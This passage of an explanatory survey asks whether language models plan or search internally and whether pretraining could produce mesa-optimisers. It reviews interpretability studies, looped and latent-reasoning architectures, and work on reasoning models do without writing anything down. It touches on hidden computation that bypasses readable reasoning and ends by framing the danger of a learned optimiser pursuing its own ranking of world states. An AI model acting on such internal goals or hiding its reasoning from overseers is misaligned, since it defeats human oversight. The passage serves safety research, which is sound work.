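Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to examine how the models succeeded when they did. Features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article. Setting these features to zero lowered the probability of "an", and multiplying them by five raised it, even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The effect was much weaker when they froze all the other features, so that the "accountant" features could influence the output only directly. The features for the planned noun therefore work mostly by activating other features that promote "an".

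Couplets gave a different result. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme sound with those for another, the larger models switched to the new sound in about 40 per cent of cases, which is forward planning. But the rhyme had little effect on the words before it, and almost none on how the second line began. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line break made the model attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

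The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they asked different questions.

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| "A" or "an" | Does steering change how often the model writes each? | Does the model write "an" when "an" is correct? |
| Words before the rhyme | With the first line deleted, do they make the rhyme more likely than chance? | With the first line present, do the words written under steering help the new rhyme more than the original words do? |

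If steering raises the rate at which a model writes "an" from 5 to 10 per cent, the model shows an effect in the first study but fails in the second. The couplet tests differ in a similar way. While the first line is present, a model can look up the rhyme sound at the last moment, so the words before the rhyme add little. Deleting the line makes even a slight contribution from those words detectable.

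Maar and colleagues' test also removes only the last word, so a model can pass it with a short phrase. If a line ends with "in the night", the words "in the" already make "night" more likely. Hanna and Ameisen found planning features for such phrases in some couplets. When they activated the one for "night" in a children's story, "She saw a cat" became "She saw a cat in the night". Even in the largest model, only about 10 per cent of such attempts produced coherent text that contained the word and had adapted to it. Much of the universal planning may therefore extend over only two or three words.

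It is also unclear whether steering changes a plan at all. It worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but any model that rhymes must store how that word sounds, so steering there may change the sound the model has to match rather than a word it has already planned. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, and steering had a pronounced effect there only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

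Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, confirmed this pattern by a different method. They replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with another rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. That model moves the rhyme information from the last word to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen-3 models of up to 32 billion parameters or Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion. Probes could read the rhyme from the line break in the largest of these, but, as with the animals in the stories, the models did not use it.

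### What base models do

The results for base models suggest that post-training did not create these abilities, although it often strengthened them. If it had created them, they would not be evidence about the effects of prediction training.

Maar and colleagues also tested the base version of every model except Qwen-3 32B, which had none available. The base models showed planning by their measures too, but they generally rhymed less consistently and scored lower than the post-trained versions. In the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, steering produced the new rhyme far less often than the models normally rhymed. But the line break still mattered in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so even that more elaborate mechanism does not depend on post-training.

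In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the base models were slightly better than the post-trained ones at choosing "an". They were much worse than the post-trained models at choosing "is" when one dog remained, although they could also do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the difference comes from the training data, because "a" and "an" appear constantly in web text, while instruction tuning concentrates on mathematics.

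Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B on programming problems. They counted a model as planning if a feature promoted a later token and if suppressing that feature early changed the next token, changed something in between, and removed the later token from the output. One problem required sorting pairs by their second item, which Python numbers as 1. The post-trained model wrote a comma after the name of the list because it was going to specify item 1 later. When they suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed.

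The researchers found planning in 13 of the 60 problems that the post-trained model could solve and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest. The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In some of its failures, it had planned for the wrong thing. For example, when writing a formula for tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the "2" that the correct formula needed and for a minus sign that led to a wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the correct formula. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that post-training improves a model's choice of plans more than it creates the ability to plan.

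The same small model did not plan the rabbit couplet. Its post-trained version completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" did not begin to affect its output until just before that word.

Jacopin's study of the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B shows that a feature can control a model's next word, which is not evidence of planning. Injecting a feature for "around" into Gemma raised the word's probability from almost zero to 0.46, but only when the feature was injected at the last token before the rhyme, where the model is choosing its next word anyway. The result at first looked like a replication of Anthropic's experiment, but in a correction of July 2026, Jacopin reported that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models.

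### Preparing on purpose or by accident

Even without planning a particular word, a model might compute something at one position that helps it predict later words. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways this could happen. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help with later words, even though it does not help with the next one. In the *breadcrumbs* case, the computation that helps with the next word happens to help with later words too.

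Ordinary training rewards both. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ the loss at position $j$. The gradient for the whole text is then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$. Those with $j > i$ change the computation at position $i$ to improve later predictions, which encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the $j > i$ terms and compared them with ordinary models.

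The first experiment used an artificial task that is very hard without preparation. The model reads random numbers, and at some positions it has to multiply each of ten earlier numbers by ten and add up the sines of the results. A two-layer network cannot easily calculate ten such sines at once, but it can calculate each one when the number arrives and add them up later. Ordinary training produced this solution. When 30 per cent of positions required the sum, the ordinary model's scaled loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Gradient descent can therefore build deliberate preparation into a transformer.

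There was much less planning ahead on ordinary text. With GPT-2's smallest architecture, the loss was 3.28 for the ordinary model and 3.40 for the myopic one. A third model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Access to earlier text therefore reduced the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or 94 per cent. At this size, most of what a model passes on to later positions seems to be a by-product of predicting the next word.

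The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues started training these models from pretrained weights because they had too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. Every model in the study was trained only to predict text, so the results are direct evidence that this training rewards some preparation, and more of it in larger models. But storing a useful number in advance is a much more limited ability than choosing a goal and working towards it.

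### How far ahead models look

Rhymes are an unusually favourable case because the first line nearly determines how the second must end. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the words that three models would write when continuing ordinary text. The probes were less accurate for words further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequency. In couplets, the rhyme also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but the probes predicted it far better. The models seem to represent distant words mainly when the form of the text calls for it. This supports nostalgebraist's doubt that long look-ahead helps with ordinary text, although a simple probe could miss a plan that a model stores in a more complicated way.

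Models may represent the topic of upcoming text further ahead than its exact words. But Pochinkov and colleagues found little evidence that Gemma 2 9B represented the next paragraph's topic before it reached the paragraph break. They judged that the model does fairly little planning ahead.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) show that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. They trained small transformers on next-token prediction and estimated how much information the activations for a prompt shared with the internal states that later produced each token. On an artificial grammar, this shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. When the task was to find a route between two points in a network, it did not fade in this way. For short routes, the prompt's activations contained more information about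 the second stop than about the first. The model may be working backwards from the goal, or the second stop may just be easier to determine.

Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy. Even when a model wrote one correct route, its activations contained more information about the other than about the decoy, 7.6 times as much for short routes and 1.45 times as much for long ones. A program that weighs up alternatives would need this kind of information. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured only correlations, which don't show that the models compared the two routes, or even that the information affected their output.

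### Why a failure to plan costs little in training

During pretraining, the training text supplies the correct word after every prediction, which researchers call *teacher forcing*. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't become part of the text the model uses for later predictions, as it does when the model is writing.

Suppose a model has not worked out that "accountant" is coming and gives "an" a probability of only 0.2. Its loss on that token is $-\log 0.2$, about 1.61. The text then supplies "an", and the model can predict "accountant" as easily as if it had planned the word. If the model were generating the text itself, it would probably write "a" and then have to either follow it with "accountant", which is ungrammatical, or name a different profession. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because the tokens a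 model writes constrain what it can write next.

In 2024, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan showed that teacher forcing can do more harm than this, by teaching a model a shortcut that stops it from learning to plan. In their task, several separate paths lead away from one starting point, and the model has to write out the path that ends at a given goal. For example, let three paths start at 10:

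- 10 → 4 → 9 → 2
- 10 → 7 → 5 → 1
- 10 → 6 → 8 → 3

The prompt lists all the links in random order and gives 10 as the start and 1 as the goal. The answer is 10, 7, 5, 1. Only the choice of 7 is difficult, because the model has to trace the path back from 1 to find it. But in training, the model sees the correct 7 before it predicts the next number. Only one link leads onwards from 7, so the model can look up 5 without knowing the goal, and then 1 in the same way.

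A model that has learned only this lookup guesses among three options at the first step, with a loss of $\log 3$, about 1.10. Its loss on the other two steps is close to zero, so its average is about 0.37. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from the first step, and the model has to learn the whole backward trace to reduce it. It could have learned parts of the trace from the later steps, but the lookup already solves those.

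Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models trained in this way chose the right path no more often than chance. Models trained to write the path in reverse could solve the task, because each step from the goal back to the start is a simple lookup. So the networks could represent a solution, but the usual training did not lead them to it. This is an example of the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised.

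Ustaomeroglu and colleagues may have found a milder version of the same failure. Their models found short routes 92 per cent of the time but long ones only 60 per cent. If the decoy also begins at the starting point, a model that guesses its first step would be right about two times in three, so it could reach 60 per cent without planning. When the researchers trained models to predict several tokens at once, success on the long routes rose to 85 per cent.

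The path task is an extreme case, because the first step reveals nothing about the goal and every later step reveals the answer. In ordinary text, people's word choices often hint at how a sentence will continue, so a model can gradually learn to anticipate later words. This may be why models learn to choose "an" before "accountant" but can fail to trace a path with only a few links.

### Chess without a built-in search

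Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that chess has too many positions for stored rules to cover. If they were right, a network without built-in search would have to learn to search in order to play well, so chess networks provide a test of their argument.

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on 10 million chess games. The network learned to predict how Stockfish, a conventional chess program that relies on search, had evaluated the moves. To play, it rates each legal move and picks the best, without following any line of play further. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster strength.

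So a network can play strong chess without a built-in search, but this result does not show whether it needs a learned one. The network may look ahead internally, or it may have learned very good rules for judging positions from the results of Stockfish's searches. In the second case, as with the bottle cap, the searching happened before the network played.

In the same year, Erik Jenner and co-workers studied the network from a different chess program, Leela Chess Zero, without the tree search it is normally combined with. They chose positions in which the best line of play consists of a move, the opponent's reply and a further move. The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token, so they could interfere with one square at a time. Interfering with the square where the later move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. They also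 found attention heads that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the later move with 92 per cent accuracy.

This is good evidence that a network can learn to look ahead within a single forward pass, and it gives the 2019 argument some support. It is not yet evidence of full search, because Jenner and co-workers followed only one line of play in each position and did not test whether the network compares several lines and picks the best. Leela's network was also trained to imitate the results of a tree search, and that training rewards looking ahead far more directly than training on web text does.

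The recurrent Sokoban networks, which play better with extra time before the first move, come closer to search. They learned only from the results of their own moves, with no search to imitate. In 2025, Thomas Bush and co-workers found representations of planned box moves in such a network and showed that changing these representations changed its behaviour. A pretrained transformer has no such recurrent state and was not trained by acting on its own plans.

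### General search or separate tricks

The language models in these studies plan in some cases where it helps but not in others, whereas a model with a single general planner should be able to plan in all of them. Qwen-3 14B plans ahead to choose "an" but does little backward planning in couplets. It also often fails to choose the Spanish article "la" for a feminine noun, a task with the same structure as choosing "an", although this may be because its Spanish is weak. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases where planning reduces the training loss most.

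The internal mechanisms also differ. In four couplets that Maar and colleagues analysed in Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the effect of steering. The heads that carry information about rhymes contributed little when models answered questions. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B switches between planning and improvising on similar programming problems, and even from one token to the next, without any clear rule. In the successful cases, features for a planned word activate others that prepare for it, but each case seems to have its own circuit.

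This makes it less likely that models of this size have the single look-ahead mechanism Maxwell fears, one that spreads to every domain. It is weaker evidence about the far more capable leading models of late 2026, because planning increased with scale in nearly all of these studies. Claude 3.5 Haiku already did something in the rabbit couplet that most of the open models did not.

Of these experiments on language, that couplet also comes closest to what Hubinger and colleagues define as search. The model had two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before it began the line, and it could use one when the researchers suppressed the other. A mesa-optimiser would also have to score the candidates against an objective it represents internally. Lindsey and co-workers found the candidates but no such objective, and the model may have used whichever word the first line had activated more strongly.

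## How recurrence has entered language models since GPT-3

In August 2020, Hubinger agreed that GPT-3's lack of recurrence should not count for much, and added that it was "pretty reasonable to expect" more recurrence in future large models. He did not specify what kind or when. Since then, developers have built models that take their own written reasoning as input, models that run the same layers several times before producing each token, and models in which some layers keep a running summary of the text.

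The recurrence objection has two parts. GPT-3 has too few layers for a long search, and it has no state of its own that it can keep revising. A design can fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

### Written reasoning as a loop

A model that writes a chain of thought reads the tokens it has already written before it produces the next one. If a model with 96 layers writes 1,000 tokens before its answer, a computation can run through up to 96,000 layers in sequence. But the last layer's result reaches the next pass through the model only as a token. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, so 1,000 tokens carry at most about two kilobytes.

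Even so, this removes the limit on what a fixed number of layers can compute. In the five-cups example, most experts think that a transformer answering at once cannot track arbitrarily long lists of swaps. A transformer that can write intermediate steps could write one of 120 symbols after each swap to record the current arrangement. Each pass then needs only the last symbol and the next swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe written tokens as "a kind of recurrent state" and work out how much power they add. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the problems that some transformer can solve by writing about $t(n)$ tokens after an input of length $n$. Then

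$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left-hand class contains the problems that a Turing machine, a standard idealised computer, solves in about $t(n)$ steps. The right-hand class contains those it can solve with about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory. For the first inclusion, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine and uses attention to look up what the machine last stored at a given place. The number of tokens therefore matters a great deal, given standard assumptions in complexity theory:

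| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Little more; it still cannot tell whether a route through one-way streets connects two places |
| About $n$ | Every automaton, including the five cups |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

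*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar result for transformers whose numbers have fixed precision, as they do in practice. Without written steps, these transformers are even weaker than TC⁰, because they cannot in general determine whether most of their inputs are 1. With $T$ written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve.

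Both theorems concern the best possible weights, which training may not find. Li and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers on problems that seem to need many steps in sequence, such as combining a list of rearrangements or repeatedly squaring a number. The networks needed only a few layers when they wrote out intermediate steps, but without those steps they needed many layers or failed.

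Chain of thought also gives a model some control over the history, because the reasoning it writes becomes part of its input. It can write down a candidate, criticise it and try another, which is a search by any reasonable definition. It can also record a random choice and keep to it, which is how the Hangman models kept their secret word.

Models usually learn most of their skill at long reasoning after pretraining, from example solutions and from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. They learn some of it during pretraining, because the data includes worked solutions that people have published. Li and colleagues point out that telling a model to think step by step already improves its answers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, object that leaving most of this to later training makes too little use of the pretraining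 data.

Chain of thought answers both halves of the recurrence objection, but for a different kind of system from the one Demski and Hubinger were discussing. A search in a reasoning model's chain of thought is weak evidence that next-word prediction alone produces a model that searches. The search also takes place in text that people can read, so it doesn't add to the serial depth between readable tokens that Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure.

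### Running the same layers again

A looped model adds depth without adding text. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens. Two layers, the *prelude* $P$, turn the text $x$ into numbers $e$. Four layers, the core $R$, then run $r$ times, and two more, the *coda* $C$, make the prediction $p$:

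$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The state $s_0$ is random. The core receives $e$ again in every loop. Geiping and colleagues justify this by analogy with gradient descent, which needs its data at every step and not only at the start. They drew the number of loops at random for each training step, averaging about 32, so that the model would work with different amounts of computation.

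The model has eight distinct layers, but when the middle four loop 32 times, a computation passes through $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers. The formula in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives the model a serial depth of roughly 10,700 operations for a text of 4,096 tokens, compared with about 8,100 for GPT-3, which has fifty times as many parameters.

The table shows its accuracy in per cent on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score 25. SciQ mostly tests recall, and the ARC challenge set is harder.

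| Loops | Layers in sequence | SciQ | ARC challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 47.1 | 24.1 |
| 4 | 20 | 84.8 | 23.0 |
| 8 | 36 | 91.5 | 32.5 |
| 16 | 68 | 93.6 | 34.4 |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5 | 38.2 |

Recall stops improving after about eight to sixteen loops, while the harder questions still benefit from 32. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved none with one loop and 42 per cent with 32, although it also wrote out its reasoning for these problems.

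To separate the effect of looping from that of the training data, Geiping and colleagues trained a second model that passed through the core only once. It had the same number of parameters and the same data. After both had trained on 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 10.2 per cent of GSM8K problems and the second model solved 2.2 per cent. The looped model used many times more computation, so the comparison shows that looping is a useful way to add computation, but it does not show that looping works better than the same number of separate layers.

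The model also benefited from more loops when the prompt contained more examples. On the ARC questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, about 20 with one example, and about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The model could be using the loops to improve a solution fitted to the examples, as von Oswald and colleagues proposed that successive layers do, or it could need more loops because it has more text to process.

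A model trained with a loop may not learn to use it. In one of Geiping and colleagues' two failed attempts, the model learned early in training to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted text equally well with one loop and with 32. The model used its recurrence only after they changed the normalisation of the layers and lowered the learning rate. This is another case of the reachability problem, because the network could express a longer computation but gradient descent had led to a shorter one.

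### Larger looped models and their stability

Zhu and colleagues took looping much further with Ouro, a family of models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and runs all 24 of its layers four times, giving 96 layers in sequence, as many as GPT-3 has. The larger model has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, so four loops give 192 layers in sequence.

After each loop $t$, Ouro makes a prediction with loss $\ell^{(t)}$, and a small *exit gate* estimates whether to stop there. For each prediction, training minimises

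$$\sum_{t} p(t)\, \ell^{(t)} - \beta H(p)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability of stopping after loop $t$, and $H(p)$ is the entropy, which is larger when the probability is spread more evenly across loops. Without the second term, the gate would drift towards always using the last loop, because later loops usually predict better and would then receive more training. In principle, the gate lets the model use one loop for an easy word and four for a hard one, which partly removes GPT-3's restriction to a fixed amount of computation per token.

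On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the smaller Ouro scored 82.4 per cent, against 59.6 for Qwen3 4B, an ordinary model almost three times its size. The larger Ouro scored 90.9, against 62.3 for Qwen3 8B. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the larger Ouro scored 74.6, slightly below Qwen3 8B's 76.6. These models differ in their training data as well as their design, and the last stages of Ouro's pretraining contained a lot of mathematics and worked solutions.

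In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but that looped models are much better at combining facts. To answer "In which country was the author of this novel born?", a model must identify the author and then look up where the author was born. A second loop can do the second lookup using the result of the first. Extra serial depth should help in this way, and combining facts this way doesn't require the model to compare alternatives.

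Reinforcement learning did not significantly improve Ouro at first, partly because the software for generating text quickly is designed for models in which every token takes the same path through the network. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports better results from rewarding the intermediate loops as well as the final output. With this training, the larger Ouro model scored 26.7 per cent on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while Qwen3 4B scored 3.3 per cent after more conventional reinforcement learning. Ouro used considerably more computation per token.

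Looped models are difficult to train. Zhu and colleagues began with eight loops and cut them to four when the loss started to spike. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trace much of the trouble to how the state passes from one loop to the next:

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)$$

If $A$ is a single number and we ignore the other terms, after 32 loops the state grows to about 21 times its original size when $A = 1.1$ and shrinks to about 3 per cent of it when $A = 0.9$. Earlier designs fixed $A$ at 1 or learned it without constraint, and the training runs that failed had learned values of 1 or more. Parcae parameterises $A$ so that it always lies between 0 and 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates that Prairie and colleagues tried, whereas the unmodified looped model did so only at the lowest.

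A 1.3-billion-parameter Parcae model scored 3.0 points higher than an ordinary transformer of the same size on a collection of benchmarks, and achieved up to 87.5 per cent of the quality of a transformer twice as large. For a fixed amount of computation, increasing the number of loops and the amount of training data together gave the best results.

Running more loops after training brought diminishing gains. A version with 140 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 with one loop, 2.97 with four and 2.95 with eight. A general search should benefit from more time on hard problems, so this levelling-off doesn't suggest that the model is running one. But most words in ordinary text can be predicted without search, so the average loss could hide a benefit on the few that can't.

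### A loop that looks like an optimiser on paper

The title of *Looped Transformers as Optimizers* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper of September 2026, seems to settle the matter. It treats the state $y_l$ after loop $l$ as a set of weights that each further loop updates by a gradient step. In its simplest form, the update is

$$y_{l+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, y_l - \eta f'(o_l), \qquad o_l = y_l + e$$

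where $\eta$ is a step size, $\lambda$ makes old values decay, and $f'$ is the slope of some local objective. Now set $\eta$ and $\lambda$ to 1 and choose the objective so that $-f'(o_l)$ equals whatever the shared layers output. The first term vanishes, the second becomes the layers' output, and the result is an ordinary loop.

This derivation works for any layers, even untrained ones, because the objective is defined by what the layers do. It therefore cannot be evidence that a looped model has learned to optimise. Huang and colleagues use the equation to design better loops and don't present it as such evidence. Their design, OperLoop, treats the layers' output as a target $t_l$ and moves the state part of the way towards it. If the state is 4, the target is 10 and the step size is 0.5, the next state is 7, ignoring any decay. The layers then compute a new target.

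They compared OperLoop with an ordinary model that has 5 billion parameters and uses about 600 million of them for each token. OperLoop had 56 per cent as many parameters, and both models used the same training computation and 18 layers in sequence. OperLoop was slightly worse at predicting text but averaged 25.6 per cent on six tests of mathematics, code and reasoning, against 23.9 per cent for the ordinary model. Since the depth was equal, this difference must come from sharing the layers and the way the state is updated. A separately trained version with six loops instead of three, and so 30 layers in sequence, averaged 31.9 per cent but used 1.67 times as much computation.

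### Hidden thoughts between tokens

The loops above restart for each token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, a method that instead connects one position to the next. It feeds the last layer's output back as the next input without first turning it into a token. The model repeats this a fixed number of times, then writes its answer. This removes the 16-bit bottleneck and gives the model a state that only it controls, so of all these designs, Coconut comes closest to meeting the 2020 objection.

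The method is slow to train because each hidden thought can be computed only after the one before it, a drawback of recurrence that Merrill and Sabharwal described in their earlier paper. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes in its survey of methods that hidden thoughts, like written ones, take up space in the context, while repeated layers do not.

GPT-2 trained with Coconut solved 34.1 per cent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 16.5 per cent when trained to answer immediately and 42.9 per cent when trained to reason in writing. Coconut outperformed written reasoning on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a path through a network of invented categories, scoring 97.0 per cent against 77.5 per cent.

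Hao and colleagues interpret the hidden thoughts as a *breadth-first search*, which explores several paths at once. They examined the thoughts by stopping the model after one or two of them and making it continue in words. In one puzzle, the model at first gave its highest probability, 0.33, to a category called "lempus". After a second thought, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch that the model had evidently kept open. If the probabilities also act as estimates of how promising each branch is, as Hao and colleagues suggest, this would be close to a mesa-optimiser's search.

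The paper's own comparisons weaken this reading. A model trained on the same schedule without the hidden thoughts still scored 95.5 per cent on ProsQA, and one with meaningless pause tokens in their place scored 96.6. Success on these puzzles therefore mostly doesn't depend on feeding the state back. The thoughts did matter on GSM8K, where the same two versions scored only 21.6 and 24.1 per cent.

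Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tested the search hypothesis on Coconut and three related methods. On ProsQA, three of the four did about as well without hidden thoughts. The researchers also added enough noise to destroy the content of a thought. A Coconut model built on Llama still solved about 20 per cent of the GSM8K problems, down from 34 per cent without the noise, whereas the same noise in written reasoning reduced accuracy almost to zero. The models had learned shortcuts that bypassed many of the thoughts.

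A single hidden thought could represent several options, but the models dropped some before exploring them properly and often failed to favour the right one in the end. Cui and colleagues conclude that the process does not faithfully carry out a structured search. Models trained to match each hidden thought to a written step relied less on shortcuts, but their thoughts represented fewer options.

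Coconut also provides little evidence about pretraining. Hao and colleagues trained it on written solutions, replacing the steps one by one with hidden thoughts. When they trained it directly on questions and answers, it scored 14.4 per cent on GSM8K, no better than a model without hidden thoughts. Gradient descent found no effective use for the recurrence without written steps to guide it.

### Layers that keep a running summary

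Developers have also brought back the older kind of recurrence, which passes a state from token to token, mainly to save memory. Attention stores data on every earlier token, while a recurrent layer stores a summary of fixed size. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba (2023) is the best-known recent design. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025) combines the two, with three recurrent layers for every layer of full attention, and needs up to 75 per cent less memory for its context. Such hybrids keep some attention because a summary loses details, as MesaNet's did when it had to find information in a long text.

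These layers have a state, but in most of them it adds hardly any serial depth. The reason is that each update is linear:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

Suppose one token halves the state $h$ and adds 3, and the next doubles it and adds 1. Together they turn $h$ into $2(0.5h + 3) + 1 = h + 7$, which is a single update of the same form. A computer can therefore combine the updates in pairs, as it can the cup swaps, and finish 2,048 of them in eleven rounds. This makes the layers fast to train, but it also means that 2,048 updates do not amount to 2,048 steps of serial computation. An older recurrent network such as an LSTM has no such shortcut, because each update passes the state through a nonlinear function.

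William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that Mamba and similar models with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the same limit that applies to transformers. So these models, too, probably cannot track five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps. In experiments, Mamba needed more layers for longer lists, as transformers did, while a simple recurrent network needed only one layer.

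The limit depends on the form of the update. In Mamba, $a_t$ multiplies each number in the state separately, so it cannot swap two of them. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that a layer can track the cups if each token can apply a full matrix to the state, which mixes the numbers. Some newer designs allow part of this mixing, but are somewhat slower or less stable as a result. Even with full matrices, the updates are linear and can be combined in pairs, so the state can track more, but the layer still doesn't take the thousands of sequential steps that an LSTM takes.

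### What models can do without writing anything down

A model that solves hard problems without writing out any reasoning must do more of its computation internally, whatever its architecture. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this ability in December 2025 by making models answer mathematics problems immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical AIME contestant three and a half minutes. The length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

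Greenblatt also found that repeating the problem, or adding several hundred filler tokens such as a count from 1 to 300, raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from about 45 to 51 per cent. Older models had not benefited from these extra tokens. The tokens give a transformer more room for parallel computation but no more layers in sequence, which suggests that serial depth is not the only limit on what a model can compute internally.

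In January 2026, Greenblatt tested whether models could chain facts together without writing down the intermediate steps. A two-step question might ask which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of American states, so the model has to recall 50 and then tin. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step ones, while every model was close to chance at four steps. A model that could carry out long hidden computations in general should not fail so soon, although the cause may be difficulty retrieving facts in the later layers rather than the number of layers.

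These figures are about a year old and very probably understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do. They also don't show how the models do it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish little about the architecture of their best systems. Better hidden reasoning could come from more layers, better training or some form of internal recurrence. Leading models are publicly known to reason in writing. Among models with published designs, hybrids with recurrent layers are already used at a large scale, while the looped models described above have at most about 5 billion parameters.

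### Whether more recurrence has meant more search

Hubinger's forecast has broadly come true, though the most widespread form of recurrence passes through readable text. Each of the other forms supplies a different part of what GPT-3 lacked.

| Form of recurrence | More layers in sequence? | A state the model can keep revising? | Usually learned in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Yes, more with every token | Yes, as text | Mostly post-training |
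| Looped layers | Yes, up to the number of loops | Only while it prepares one token | Pretraining |
| Coconut's hidden thoughts | Yes, more with every thought | Yes, but it cannot erase old thoughts | Training after pretraining |
| Mamba and similar layers | Hardly any | Yes, of fixed size | Pretraining |

Looped models are the most useful of these for the 2020 question of whether pretraining produces mesa-optimisers, because they learn to use their extra depth from predicting text. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that more time for computation makes mesa-optimisers more likely. Looped models are consistent with this, since they gain most on problems that take several steps. But a model would also gain most on these problems if it used the extra depth to carry out a longer deduction, or to look up one fact after another, without weighing alternatives.

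The evidence from inside the model is also thin. Geiping and colleagues tracked their model's state from loop to loop and found that it settled quickly for most words. It took longer to settle at important words in a question, and at some numbers it kept moving in a regular orbit. It followed much the same course from different random starting points. An algorithm that improves a solution step by step could behave like this, but so could many others, and nobody has identified an objective that these movements serve.

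Better evidence could come from experiments like those on the recurrent Sokoban networks, where altering the moves stored in a network's state changed how it played. Running the same kind of experiment on a looped and a non-looped language model with the same depth and training data could test whether recurrence makes pretraining more likely to produce a search. The studies of looped models described here measured accuracy, stability and the paths that states follow, and none has shown that recurrence has this effect.

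## Whether an optimiser learned from text would have goals of its own

Even if a language model searches while it predicts, the danger depends on the objective of that search. The small transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained fitted a linear rule to their input sequence. Their objective, if they had one, was low prediction error on that sequence, which does not involve ranking states of the world. The danger described in the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisers comes from a system that does rank them and chooses its outputs to bring about the states it ranks highest.

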